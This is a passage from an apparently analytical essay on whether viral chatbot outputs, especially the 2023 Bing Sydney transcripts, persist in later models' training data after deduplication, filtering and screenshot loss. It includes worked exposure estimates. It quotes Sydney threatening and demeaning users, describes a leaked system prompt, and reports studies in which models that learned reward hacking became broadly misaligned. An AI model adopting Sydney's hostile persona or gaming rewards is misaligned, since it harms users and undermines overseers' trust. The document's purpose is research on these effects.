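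Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, the model trained on extra misaligned documents chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. The aligned documents still helped after this training, and when a prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

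Documents that the researchers added only near the end of training changed the models' choices more than a far larger number of documents spread throughout training. Some ways of adding misaligned documents late produced an increase in misaligned choices that remained after post-training.

The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost. Their test used a choice between two written options, which is a crude measure of behavior. Their post-training was simpler than that of leading developers and did not target the kinds of misconduct in the test.

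Text can also change which behaviors a model associates with each other. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a reward during training. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned more broadly, but this stopped happening when the researchers used documents in the style of pretraining text to break the association between cheating and bad behavior. Ordinary safety training made the models behave well in chat-like tests, but they stayed misaligned when carrying out tasks as agents. Commentary on a viral reply may therefore affect what a model learns from it. An article that explains a threat as a software fault could have a different effect from one that presents it as the chatbot's true character, though neither study tested this.

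### From planted passages to viral transcripts

Suppose deduplication leaves one full repost of a 400-word transcript, a thousand articles that quote the same 25 words from it, and two thousand articles that only paraphrase it. The experiments suggest a model would learn something very different from each group.

The model probably couldn't reproduce the transcript from the single repost. The thousand quotations give it about a thousand chances to learn the quoted line, and it could learn the wording even if many writers changed a word or two. The quotations also connect the line to the chatbot's name in many different sentences. The paraphrases teach the model little about the exact wording but help it learn what happened, especially if they explain it in different ways.

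Almost all the evidence about behavior comes from descriptions of what AI systems did and why, such as the documents in *Alignment Pretraining*. None of that paper's experiments compares these descriptions with repeated transcripts. A transcript might have more influence because its form matches what a chatbot has to write, or less if nothing on the page identifies the speaker as an AI.

Hubble's planted chats provide limited evidence about what models learn from transcripts. The models memorized the conversations, but they did hardly better than chance when matching a username to one of ten personality descriptions. When they had to match a description to a username, the best result was 34%, for chats with 64 copies. Those conversations were between ordinary people with randomly assigned names, whereas a famous chatbot's name appears all over the web. A persona such as Sydney, from Microsoft's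 Bing chatbot, appears in both transcripts and extensive commentary, and none of these experiments planted that combination.

The planted texts differ from viral ones in other ways too. Shilov and colleagues used 100-token passages, which are about three times as long as a 25-word quotation but much shorter than a long transcript. They inserted the passages into unrelated books, with no surrounding discussion of them. A viral line is also unusual by definition, while the rest of the transcript may be standard chatbot prose that a model can predict without having memorized it. Researchers testing whether a model has memorized a transcript therefore need comparison passages from similar conversations that did not spread.

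The invented documents about AI conduct were also more consistent than public discussion is. Each set showed AI systems making the same kind of choice thousands of times. Real coverage of a threatening reply includes fear, amusement and suspicion that the reply was faked. No experiment has yet measured what a model learns from that mixture.

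## The Bing Sydney transcripts in later models

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft began offering a chat version of its Bing search engine, which ran on an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4. Users soon shared conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or declared its love. It sometimes called itself Sydney. According to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*, a company spokesperson said Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature that Microsoft had started testing in India in late 2020. Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, and within a few weeks the Sydney persona had become hard to bring out.

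### Copies of the conversations

The best-known items reached the web in very different forms.

| Item | Kind of copy | What a text-only corpus could keep |
|---|---|---|
| A test user's conversation, pasted into a Microsoft support forum in November 2022 | Full repost | The pasted exchange |
| The chatbot's hidden instructions, in a public file on GitHub | Full repost | All of the leaked text |
| The same instructions in blogs and articles | Quotation | Some of the rules, with commentary |
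| Threats to Marvin von Hagen, who had tweeted the instructions | Screenshot copies, then quotations | A few short lines |
| An argument over whether the year was 2022 | Screenshot copies, then paraphrases | A summary and perhaps one line |
| Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation, in the New York Times | Full repost, plus a column that quotes it | Everything, if the crawler has access |

The forum conversation attracted wide attention only after the launch, when writers quoted different parts of it. Fortune (2023) printed a 52-word reply that begins "That is a useless action". On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a 51-word passage in which the chatbot calls itself "perfect and superior". Each is nearly 70 tokens long, enough for substring deduplication to remove repeated copies. The chatbot's best-known line to von Hagen, "My rules are more important than not harming you", is too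 short to be removed this way.

Evan Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), a widely read compilation on the forum LessWrong, loses much of its content without its screenshots. Hubinger included only examples that had screenshots, as evidence that they were real. Without the images, five of his eleven numbered examples are blank, and only three contain any of the chatbot's own words. The comments below are far longer than the surviving quotations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1* (2023) shortens and rearranges Hubinger's examples, repeats the chatbot's lines to von Hagen word for word, and misspells von Hagen's name in the heading above them.

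The leaked instructions exist in several versions. In the one Willison quoted, the chatbot introduces itself as Bing only at the start of a conversation, while in another it always does so. AI Incident Database's *Improv AI* reproduces the rules as a numbered list inside an essay about improvised theater. Commenters under Hubinger's post disagreed about how far to trust such leaks. One had obtained the same text many times, while another thought the chatbot had probably made up parts of it and left out others. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules extracted by a student named Kevin Liu were genuine, but longer purported leaks also circulated, and a corpus may well contain both.

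Commentary about Sydney has also been reposted in full. A year after the conversation, an Australian news site republished a New York Times column by Roose, *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*. The LessWrong post *Sydney Bing Wikipedia Article* reproduces the text of an encyclopedia article about the episode. A crawler that can't open the original page may still save an account of Sydney from copies like these.

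### Fables by Sydney

In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) present a collection of stories for studying how later models imitate the Sydney persona. They sent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta an imaginary parent's request for a very long fairy tale about two animals, with a hidden metaphor. The six topics included the model's own "situation", the coexistence of humans and AI, and the ideal relationship between two AIs. Seven animals, including an octopus, a duck and a hedgehog, gave 21 possible pairs.

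Each model wrote under three system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. One was empty and served as the default. Another was the original Bing prompt, as leaked in February 2023, and the researchers call the resulting persona Classic Sydney. The remaining prompt was only "You are Sydney". They call this persona Memetic Sydney, because the model has to rely on what it has learned about the name. With 12 models, the total is

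12 models × 3 personas × 6 topics × 21 pairs = 4,536 texts

or 126 for each model and persona.

Some of these texts are refusals. Under the Bing prompt, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests (47%) and GPT-4o refused 25 (20%), the two highest rates. The prompt caused trouble in every model when the topic was the model's own situation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected that it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the fables. All the models also wrote shorter stories under the Bing prompt. Because the prompt is long and full of prohibitions, these results are hard to interpret as evidence of what the models knew about Sydney. The refusals also leave only 67 stories by Claude 3 Opus as Classic Sydney, with few or none on some topics.

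The original chatbot tended to produce strings of short, nearly identical sentences, a habit that Milička and Bednářová attribute to badly chosen settings for sampling its words. They found the same habit in recent models prompted with "You are Sydney", although these models don't have the sampling problem. In a fable by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a character named Meridian could admit, "I don't know. I'm confused. I'm afraid", followed by two more short confessions, and her friend Spindle has five of his own in the same pattern. These lines resemble the forum transcript, in which the chatbot told a user, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed."

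#### What the fables can support

One passage can't establish that the model learned this rhythm from Sydney. Children's stories are full of repetition, and Claude might write the same way under the empty prompt. Milička and Bednářová offer the passage as an example and explicitly leave a full analysis of style to others, so they don't compare how often each persona uses this rhythm. They also assume that Sydney's texts entered the training data. They cite the forum thread, Hubinger's post and Roose's article to show that the texts spread online, but don't search any corpus for them.

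Even if the effect is real, it may come from commentary. Milička and Bednářová point out that Memetic Sydney need not closely match the original, because so much has been written about Sydney. Some of that writing describes the style directly. Hubinger, for instance, mentions repetition as a reason to believe the screenshots were real. A model could learn from such remarks that Sydney repeats itself, although it could presumably copy the exact rhythm more easily if it also had some transcripts to learn from. As with the planted texts, knowing about a persona, reproducing its words and behaving like it are separate effects.

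The public collection already allows a better test. A researcher could compare how often consecutive sentences begin with the same words in the default and Memetic versions of each story, which share a model, a topic and a pair of animals. This would show whether "You are Sydney" changes the style, but any human name might make a model write more emotionally than an empty prompt does. To test for that, the researcher could generate the same stories with "You are" followed by a name that no famous chatbot has had, preferably several names, including that of another city.

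Models trained before 2023 would be a further control. The collection includes versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI originally trained before the episode, though later updates could have added newer text. If S is the rate of repetition under "You are Sydney" and N is the rate under an ordinary name, the quantity of interest is

D = (S − N) in newer models − (S − N) in older models

A clearly positive D would suggest that something that changed between the two generations gave the name its effect. Evidence from these two old models would still be weak, because newer models are also better at following any instruction to play a character. A test on an open model with a known training cutoff and no chat training would give clearer evidence.

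Anyone reusing the collection would also need to establish which models it includes. Milička and Bednářová say there are 12 but list 11, and their entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro has the identifier of Gemini 1.5 Pro, perhaps because two entries were merged. The mistake matters because the comparison depends on when each model's training ended. The researchers also deleted introductory paragraphs and suggested follow-up questions, which were typical of Classic Sydney, but they published a list of the deleted paragraphs.

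### Branwen's argument about later models

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in February 2023 that Sydney would outlast anything Microsoft did to the chatbot, and he returned to the subject in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024). His argument involves two mechanisms, retrieval and training. Bing could search the web while it answered, so an article about Sydney could shape its replies soon after publication. Bing threatened von Hagen after finding his tweets this way. The effect of retrieval stops when the search results change. In training, every article, tweet, forum comment and screenshot about Sydney that enters a corpus makes the persona easier for a future model to produce.

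By 2024 Branwen thought he could see the effects of training. He considered the best examples to be samples from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model. A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant. He gives several reasons to expect Sydney there: Meta collects data heavily, a model this large needs few examples to learn something, its training had ended recently, and no assistant persona hides the others. He also mentions Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft Copilot, as Bing's chatbot was renamed. Copilot is poor evidence because users could reportedly still reach the original model through one of its settings until August 2024.

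Branwen also noticed that much of the original text was available only in images. He predicted that Sydney would be stronger in Llama 4, which was trained on images as well as text. His prediction assumes that the screenshots passed the image filters, that the model could read them, and that reading a reply teaches a model to write it. The last assumption is doubtful if the training loss is computed only on text, not on images. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction by publishing a comparison of the two Llama generations.

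He was less sure about ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers were using more synthetic data, which might displace web pages, and he expected them to discard or downweight screenshots from Twitter as low quality. He still expected the persona to be present but hard to elicit, perhaps needing so much prompting that skeptics would say the prompt had created it. That objection is reasonable, because a hidden persona and an absent one may look the same in ordinary use. To tell them apart, researchers would need access to the base model, or a control prompt of equal length about an invented chatbot.

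In a later exchange, Branwen accepted that he would expect much less effect if a developer gave a model a strong personality before training it on text about Sydney, just as a person can play Sydney without becoming it. He thought that starting from older, carefully selected data would also help. He doubted that ordinary quality filters would be enough, because they would keep a New York Times article that quotes Sydney at length. This objection fits what the open pipelines do, but it applies to pretraining. His point about personality depends on the order of training, and developers normally pretrain a model before they give it an assistant's character.

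#### Reports from base models

The most famous sample is about Roose himself. The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (2024) is his account of trying to improve his reputation among chatbots. In a passage that Longreads excerpted, a user asked a version of Llama 3, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" The model answered with a several-paragraph rant that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose."

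This hatred can't be simply copied from the transcript, because there Sydney told Roose that it loved him. Hatred better fits what happened afterward, when Roose's article came out and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot. The model may have learned that story from commentary and worked out how such a character would feel. The question also encourages a hostile answer, because "these days" implies a history between the two. Roose adds that readers had sent him screenshots of other chatbots responding to his name with hostility, but these are a skewed sample because people have little reason to send a journalist a polite answer about himself.

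*Selection pressures on LM personas* states that Sydney is "very much present" in Llama models and that people try to bring it out. It argues that striking personas spread because people discuss them, whereas a persona that asked users to delete the conversation would leave hardly any trace. The same bias affects the evidence about Sydney, since a user who tries twenty prompts will post the one that worked. The essay also reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B slips fairly spontaneously into Jabberwacky, a chatbot from the 1990s. Jabberwacky had far less press coverage than Sydney, so if that report is right, the amount of coverage doesn't by itself determine which persona appears.

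Researchers could measure how often a base model produces Sydney-like text rather than rely on anecdotes. They could give the model a neutral opening, such as a conversation between a person and an unnamed search assistant, and generate a thousand continuations. Readers who don't know which model produced the continuations would mark the ones that resemble Sydney. If they marked none, the true rate would very probably be below 0.3%, because the 95% upper limit for zero cases in n trials is about 3/n.

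### Counting Sydney's phrases in open corpora

No one seems to have counted how often Sydney's lines occur in a training corpus, which makes all these arguments harder to judge. Tools for doing so exist. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts phrases of any length in corpora of trillions of tokens, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) offers similar tools. As *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) explains, publishing a dataset of many terabytes does not let people see what is in it.

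The harder problem is that most of the corpora anyone can search online, as listed in Infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, contain little or nothing from after Sydney's launch.

| Corpus | Documents | Tokens | Likely use for Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 365 million | 198 billion | None, but useful as a check |
| The Pile | 211 million | 383 billion | None, but useful as a check |
| RedPajama | 931 million | 1.39 trillion | The earliest coverage at most |
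| Dolma 1.7 | 3.40 billion | 2.60 trillion | The earliest coverage at most |
| DCLM-baseline | 2.95 billion | 4.34 trillion | Perhaps the forum thread of November 2022 |

DCLM-baseline is the largest of these, but it comes from Common Crawl pages collected before 2023, so a count of zero there wouldn't show whether deduplication or filtering had removed the transcripts. FineWeb would be a much better place to look because its snapshots extend well past February 2023. It isn't on the list, so someone would have to index it with infini-gram's public code.

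Infini-gram matches tokens, not letters, and a word directly after a quotation mark may become a different token from the same word after a space. Punctuation also varies between sources. Willison puts the comma after "Bing Search" outside the closing quotation mark, while *Improv AI* puts it inside. It is therefore safer to search for the middle of a sentence, such as "are more important than not harming you" or "does not disclose the internal alias". A phrase that also occurs in C4 or the Pile, which both predate the episode, is too ordinary to use.

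Sydney's repetitive style also makes copies harder to count. In one forum conversation, the chatbot called the user "either foolish or hopeless", "either delusional or paranoid" and "either ignorant or stubborn". Someone who found all three phrases in a corpus might mistake them for altered copies of one sentence, and a search for their shared opening would count a single page several times.

To find paraphrases, researchers could search for names that occur close together. Infini-gram can search for terms within 100 tokens of each other by default, or up to 1,000. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, it examines only a random subset of the documents, so it can wrongly return zero matches for a rare combination. "Sydney" would surely exceed that limit because of the city. "Kevin Roose" together with "Bing" should work better. The engine can also return the matching documents, so readers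 could sort a sample into full reposts, quotations and paraphrases, and note which are mostly commentary.

Such a count covers only the copies that remain after filtering and deduplication. To learn how many copies the pipeline removed, researchers would need to search the same snapshots before those steps. They would also need the upsampling weights to estimate how often a model saw the transcripts in training.

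Researchers can also start a search from a model's output. OLMoTrace, which *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* presents alongside infini-gram, finds word-for-word matches between an open model's output and its training data. Researchers could address one of the Allen Institute's Olmo models as Sydney and trace its reply. A long match with the forum transcript would show that the model had trained on those words, but not that they caused the reply. Olmo 2 would probably produce few matches, because most of its web text comes from DCLM-baseline, so it is a promising control. If its replies are hostile when it is told "You are Sydney", much of the persona may come from older stories about machines.

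## Whether viral replies weigh more or less than their numbers

Even with a complete count, whether Sydney's lines are over- or underrepresented in a corpus depends on what the count is compared with. A reply's effective exposure, the number of times training presents it to the model, can be low compared with the number of pages that carry it but very high compared with the number of times the chatbot produced it.

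### Three baselines

The most obvious baseline is the number of public appearances, A, which counts every page, post and picture that shows or retells the reply. If E is the effective exposure, the weight by appearances is E/A. A value of 1 means that the model trains on the reply once for every public appearance.

Another possible baseline is the number of people who saw the reply. Pipelines mostly don't use this number, because a crawler saves a page the same way whether ten people read it or ten million. If a screenshot reached ten million people and a blog post with the full text reached fifty, a text-only corpus would contain only the blogger's copy. Audience size matters mainly when developers select pages by popularity, as OpenAI did for WebText, or when readers make more copies. Nobody expects a model to train on a text once per reader, so this baseline is useful only for comparing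 texts with each other. For example, a page of terms and conditions that hardly anyone reads can have more training exposure per reader than a famous post.

The reply's share of everything the chatbot has written gives a very different result. Suppose the chatbot has given N replies, and training presents the average reply m times. The viral reply makes up 1/N of the replies and E/(N·m) of their total exposure. Dividing its share of the exposure by its share of the replies gives

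weight by share = (E / (N·m)) / (1/N) = E / m

Almost all replies stay in private conversations, so m, the average number of corpus copies per reply, is tiny. If a chatbot gives a billion replies and 100,000 of them each enter the corpus once, m is 0.0001. A viral reply that appears in 1,000 places but survives as a single copy then has a weight by appearances of 0.001, because one copy remains from 1,000 appearances, and a weight by share of 10,000, because it has 10,000 times as many copies as the average reply. If no copy survives, perhaps because every appearance was a screenshot, the weight is zero on any baseline.

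### A reply with a thousand appearances

Suppose a chatbot writes a striking 400-word reply that appears publicly 1,000 times. Of these, 600 are screenshots, which add nothing to a text-only corpus. The other 400 are pages of text, of which 200 are near-identical full reposts, 150 are articles that quote the same 100 words, and 50 are paraphrases. Assume that a crawler saves all 400 pages, that every page passes the filters, and that different people wrote the articles and paraphrases independently.

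One developer deduplicates globally and then removes repeated passages. MinHash reduces the 200 reposts to one page. Substring removal leaves the 100 quoted words in only one place, either that page or one of the articles. The corpus then has about one copy of the chatbot's words and 200 pages of commentary or retelling.

Another developer runs MinHash within each snapshot, as FineWeb's builders did. This keeps one repost per snapshot and all the quoting articles and paraphrases. If every page stays online for ten snapshots, the corpus has 10 full transcripts, 1,500 quoting articles and 500 paraphrases.

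A third developer deduplicates globally and repeats pages on TxT360's schedule. If the crawler saved each page once, the cluster of 200 reposts has a weight of 8, and each article and paraphrase has a weight of 1. Training then uses 8 copies of the full transcript, 150 articles that quote it and 50 paraphrases.

Those weights may be too low for pages that stay online. *TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024), the dataset's documentation, shows that the duplicate counts include copies from different snapshots. Its sample document has 166 copies from 57 snapshots. Over ten snapshots, the 200 reposts would become 2,000 copies with a weight of 10, and each article or paraphrase would become 10 copies with a weight of 5. The numbers could be lower for pages that never changed, because the team removed many exact copies before counting the rest.

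| Pipeline | Full transcripts | Articles | Paraphrases | Copies of the 100 quoted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global deduplication and substring removal | 1 | 150, nearly all without the quotation | 50 | 1 |
| MinHash within each of ten snapshots | 10 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,510 |
| Global deduplication with TxT360's weights, one snapshot | 8 | 150 | 50 | 158 |
| The same, with all copies from ten snapshots counted | 10 | 750 | 250 | 760 |

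If every screenshot shows the whole reply, the 100 quoted words appear publicly 950 times and the other 300 words appear 800 times. In any of these pipelines, those 300 words occur at most 10 times during training, or about 1% of their public appearances. For the quoted words, the figure ranges from 0.1% to 160%, depending on the pipeline.

### Copies as a share of the corpus

The 160% figure is partly misleading, because per-snapshot deduplication also keeps ten copies of every other distinct page that stays online for ten snapshots. Wei and colleagues concluded from their planted texts that memorization depends on a passage's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, so it makes sense to divide the number of copies by the number of tokens.

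In the FineWeb experiments, Penedo and colleagues started with 36 trillion tokens and ended up with 20 trillion after per-snapshot deduplication, or 4 trillion after global deduplication. *TxT360* gives about 5 trillion tokens after global deduplication and more than 15 trillion once the weights repeat some of them. The next table uses these realistic totals and again assumes that every page stays online for ten snapshots.

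| Copies per trillion tokens | Full transcript | The 100 quoted words | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 56 | 97 | 14 |
| MinHash within each snapshot | 0.5 | 76 | 25 |
| Global MinHash, no weights | 0.25 | 38 | 13 |
| Global MinHash with TxT360's weights | 0.7 | 51 | 17 |

All three methods cut the full transcript's share by about 99%. The quoted words' share falls by between 20% and 60%. The paraphrases' share falls very little under global deduplication and rises by 80% under per-snapshot deduplication, because they keep all their copies while the corpus shrinks. TxT360 was filtered differently from FineWeb, so small differences between the rows mean little.

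Deduplication therefore changes the kind of text a corpus contains about the reply much more than the amount. Before deduplication, the corpus would contain four copies of the full exchange for every paraphrase, and afterward it would contain between 24 and 50 paraphrases for every copy of the full exchange.

### Short-lived pages, blocked sites and OCR

Suppose each page appears in only one snapshot. If all the pages appear in the same snapshot, per-snapshot deduplication leaves 1 full transcript, 150 quoting pages and 50 paraphrases. If the reposts are instead spread across ten snapshots, with 20 in each, 10 full transcripts remain, one from each snapshot.

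For such short-lived coverage, global deduplication gives the quoted words a larger share than per-snapshot deduplication does. Their 151 copies come to about 38 per trillion tokens after global deduplication, which leaves 4 trillion tokens, and about 8 per trillion after per-snapshot deduplication, which leaves 20 trillion. Global deduplication removes the repeated crawls of long-lasting pages, so anything that appeared only once makes up more of what remains. News articles about a brief sensation would also gain share, along with the junk that Penedo and colleagues found.

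Blocking the crawler removes more copies when the blocked sites hold articles quoting the reply than when they hold reposts, because deduplication would have removed most of the reposts anyway. If a forum with 180 of the 200 reposts blocks the crawler, the other 20 still leave one full transcript per snapshot. With TxT360's weights and a single snapshot, the transcript's weight falls from 8 to 5. If publishers block the crawler from 100 of the 150 articles, the quoted words fall from 1,510 copies to 510 under per-snapshot deduplication.

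If a developer used OCR to extract the text of all 600 screenshots perfectly and stored it with little else on each page, the extracted texts would join the 200 reposts in one cluster of 800. Deduplication would still leave one copy, and TxT360's weight for a single snapshot would still be 8. With bad OCR, more copies could survive. If one word in twenty were wrong at random, each extracted text would have about a 30% chance of matching a clean repost under FineWeb's settings, so about 420 of the 600 would fail to match it directly. Chains of matches among the damaged copies would remove many of these, but dozens might well survive. The experiments with altered passages suggest that a model learns much of the wording from copies with so few errors.

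### The case for less

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* comes closest to a published case that a viral reply counts for little. The group writes scenarios about future AI and argues that they won't make AI systems misaligned, partly because anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean" compared with all the other text that shapes a model. It doesn't argue from deduplication or screenshots, and nobody else seems to have published such an argument. That argument would rest on the first three premises below. The fourth adapts the group's point to a viral reply.

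1. Deduplication reduces full reposts to a handful of copies. This depends on the pages being nearly identical and on the software comparing them. Long essays around a transcript can protect it from MinHash, and deduplicating a corpus in 32 shards can leave up to 32 copies of a plain repost. Sharding only raises the result from one copy to a few dozen, so the premise survives it. The essays are a real exception, and it would take a survey of actual reposts to find out how common they are. It seems likely that most people who paste a long transcript add only a short remark, but that is a guess.

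2. Screenshots contribute no text. A defender of the opposite view would answer that many models now train on images too. But a picture has to get through filters for shape and repetition, and many models never have to predict the words in it, only the text around it. Transcribing the pictures first avoids that problem, but accurate transcriptions of the same reply are duplicates of one another. Screenshots could still add a good deal if a captioning model described each one in different words. They would then count as paraphrases, and the 600 largest losses in the example would become gains for the claim, though not for the wording.

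3. Crawlers can't reach many of the places where replies spread, such as private groups and social networks that require a login. Some developers can buy what others can't crawl, but a license doesn't turn a screenshot into text. The premise is less important than it looks for social media, because journalists retype the best lines on pages that crawlers may be able to open. It has more force when newspapers block crawlers, since they hold the copies that deduplication would have kept.

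4. The surviving text is too small a part of the corpus to affect how a model behaves. In the per-snapshot pipeline, about 2,000 pages of 800 words each come to some 2.1 million tokens, or a ten-millionth of 20 trillion. Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices by adding documents that made up about 1% of the training text, nearly 100,000 times as large a share. One could object that repetition matters more than volume. That is true for wording, but there is no comparable evidence for behavior.

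AI Futures Project adds that self-fulfilling effects usually require extremely salient text and little later training against the behavior. In an experiment it discusses, models' tendency to cheat for rewards dropped steeply after every kind of post-training that addressed behavior, and some of it remained only after training on the format of answers. Tice and colleagues have less confidence in later training, citing research that found models tend to revert to habits from pretraining. But their own evidence comes from removing or adding billions of tokens about AI, so the disagreement concerns the whole public discussion of AI much more than any single reply.

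### The case for more

On the other side, Branwen, like Milička and Bednářová, holds that text by and about Sydney spread into later models' training data. All three discuss a widely covered persona rather than a single reply, and none of them compares the persona's exposure with a baseline, so no one is known to make the argument below. Its first three premises concern how often the reply appears, and the last concerns the reply's share of what the chatbot wrote.

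1. Quotations and paraphrases survive deduplication. The obvious counterexample is the first pipeline, where substring removal cuts the 100 quoted words from all but one page. Real pipelines are often less thorough. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that developers commonly run suffix-array methods separately within shards, which leaves duplicates in different shards undetected. If the 151 pages with the quotation went into 32 shards at random, about 32 copies would remain, and with 1,000 shards about 140 would. A quotation of 25 words is too short for the usual limit and would survive everywhere. Semantic deduplication could remove some of the paraphrases, but most developers don't seem to use it.

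Fifty paraphrases may also carry less weight than their number suggests. Kazdan and colleagues found that texts with the same meaning act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. A capable model may therefore learn much the same thing from each retelling. The retellings would strengthen its knowledge that the chatbot made the threat, but the fiftieth would add little to the first few.

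2. Pages that stay online enter the corpus repeatedly. Zyphra, the AI company behind Zyda-2, counted the duplicates in a version of FineWeb-Edu whose builders had deduplicated only within snapshots. The number of clusters falls sharply from a size of about 100, close to the number of snapshots, as one would expect if lasting pages account for many of the smaller clusters. However, the company found a similar drop in DCLM, whose builders had used ten shards, and it thinks quality filtering explains part of the pattern.

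A more serious objection is that repeated crawls add copies of every page that stays online, including product manuals and recipes. Coverage of a viral reply gains a larger share only if it stays online longer than the pages it competes with. A newspaper article may well do so, but a forum thread or social network post may not. TxT360's metadata can help test this, because for many documents it records both the number of copies and the number of snapshots they came from. A page that stayed at one address would have about one copy per snapshot. The sample document has almost three, so the crawler must have found it at several addresses or saved it several times in one crawl. Researchers could check which pattern known viral transcripts follow.

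3. Some developers use duplicate counts to repeat a page. This restores little of what the reposts lost, since TxT360's weights stop at 10. Repetition may also become less useful. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research by Muennighoff and others, who found that developers could repeat web data about four times before the returns diminished significantly. That result concerns a model's general performance, though. Memorization follows a different pattern, and the book passages in the Hubble experiments needed far more than four copies before they were reliably detectable.

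Eight or ten repeats of the transcript are probably still too few for memorization, so the weights matter more for the articles. If TxT360 counts ten crawls of each article, the quoted words go from 151 copies to 760, which is in the range where memorization becomes plausible.

4. The chatbot's ordinary replies rarely become public. The shared conversations that Yan and colleagues collected are presumably a minute fraction of what the five chatbots wrote. Their search will have missed some, but most conversations have no public link at all.

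The best objection is that ordinary chatbot writing also enters training data when people publish it under their own names and when developers produce it in bulk. Tice and colleagues, for example, had several models write almost 15 million documents for their experiments. These texts add model-written prose to training, but most of them are not replies from the chatbot that produced the viral output, so they barely change its average exposure, m.

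A developer could raise m by training on its chatbot's conversation logs. If it used a tenth of the billion replies once each, m would be about 0.1, and a viral reply with one surviving web copy would have 10 times the weight of an average reply instead of 10,000 times. If the developer used all the replies, the viral one would appear twice, once from the logs and once from the web. Deduplicating the two sources together might remove one copy, and the full reply would then count as much as any other, though the 150 articles would still repeat its best hundred words.
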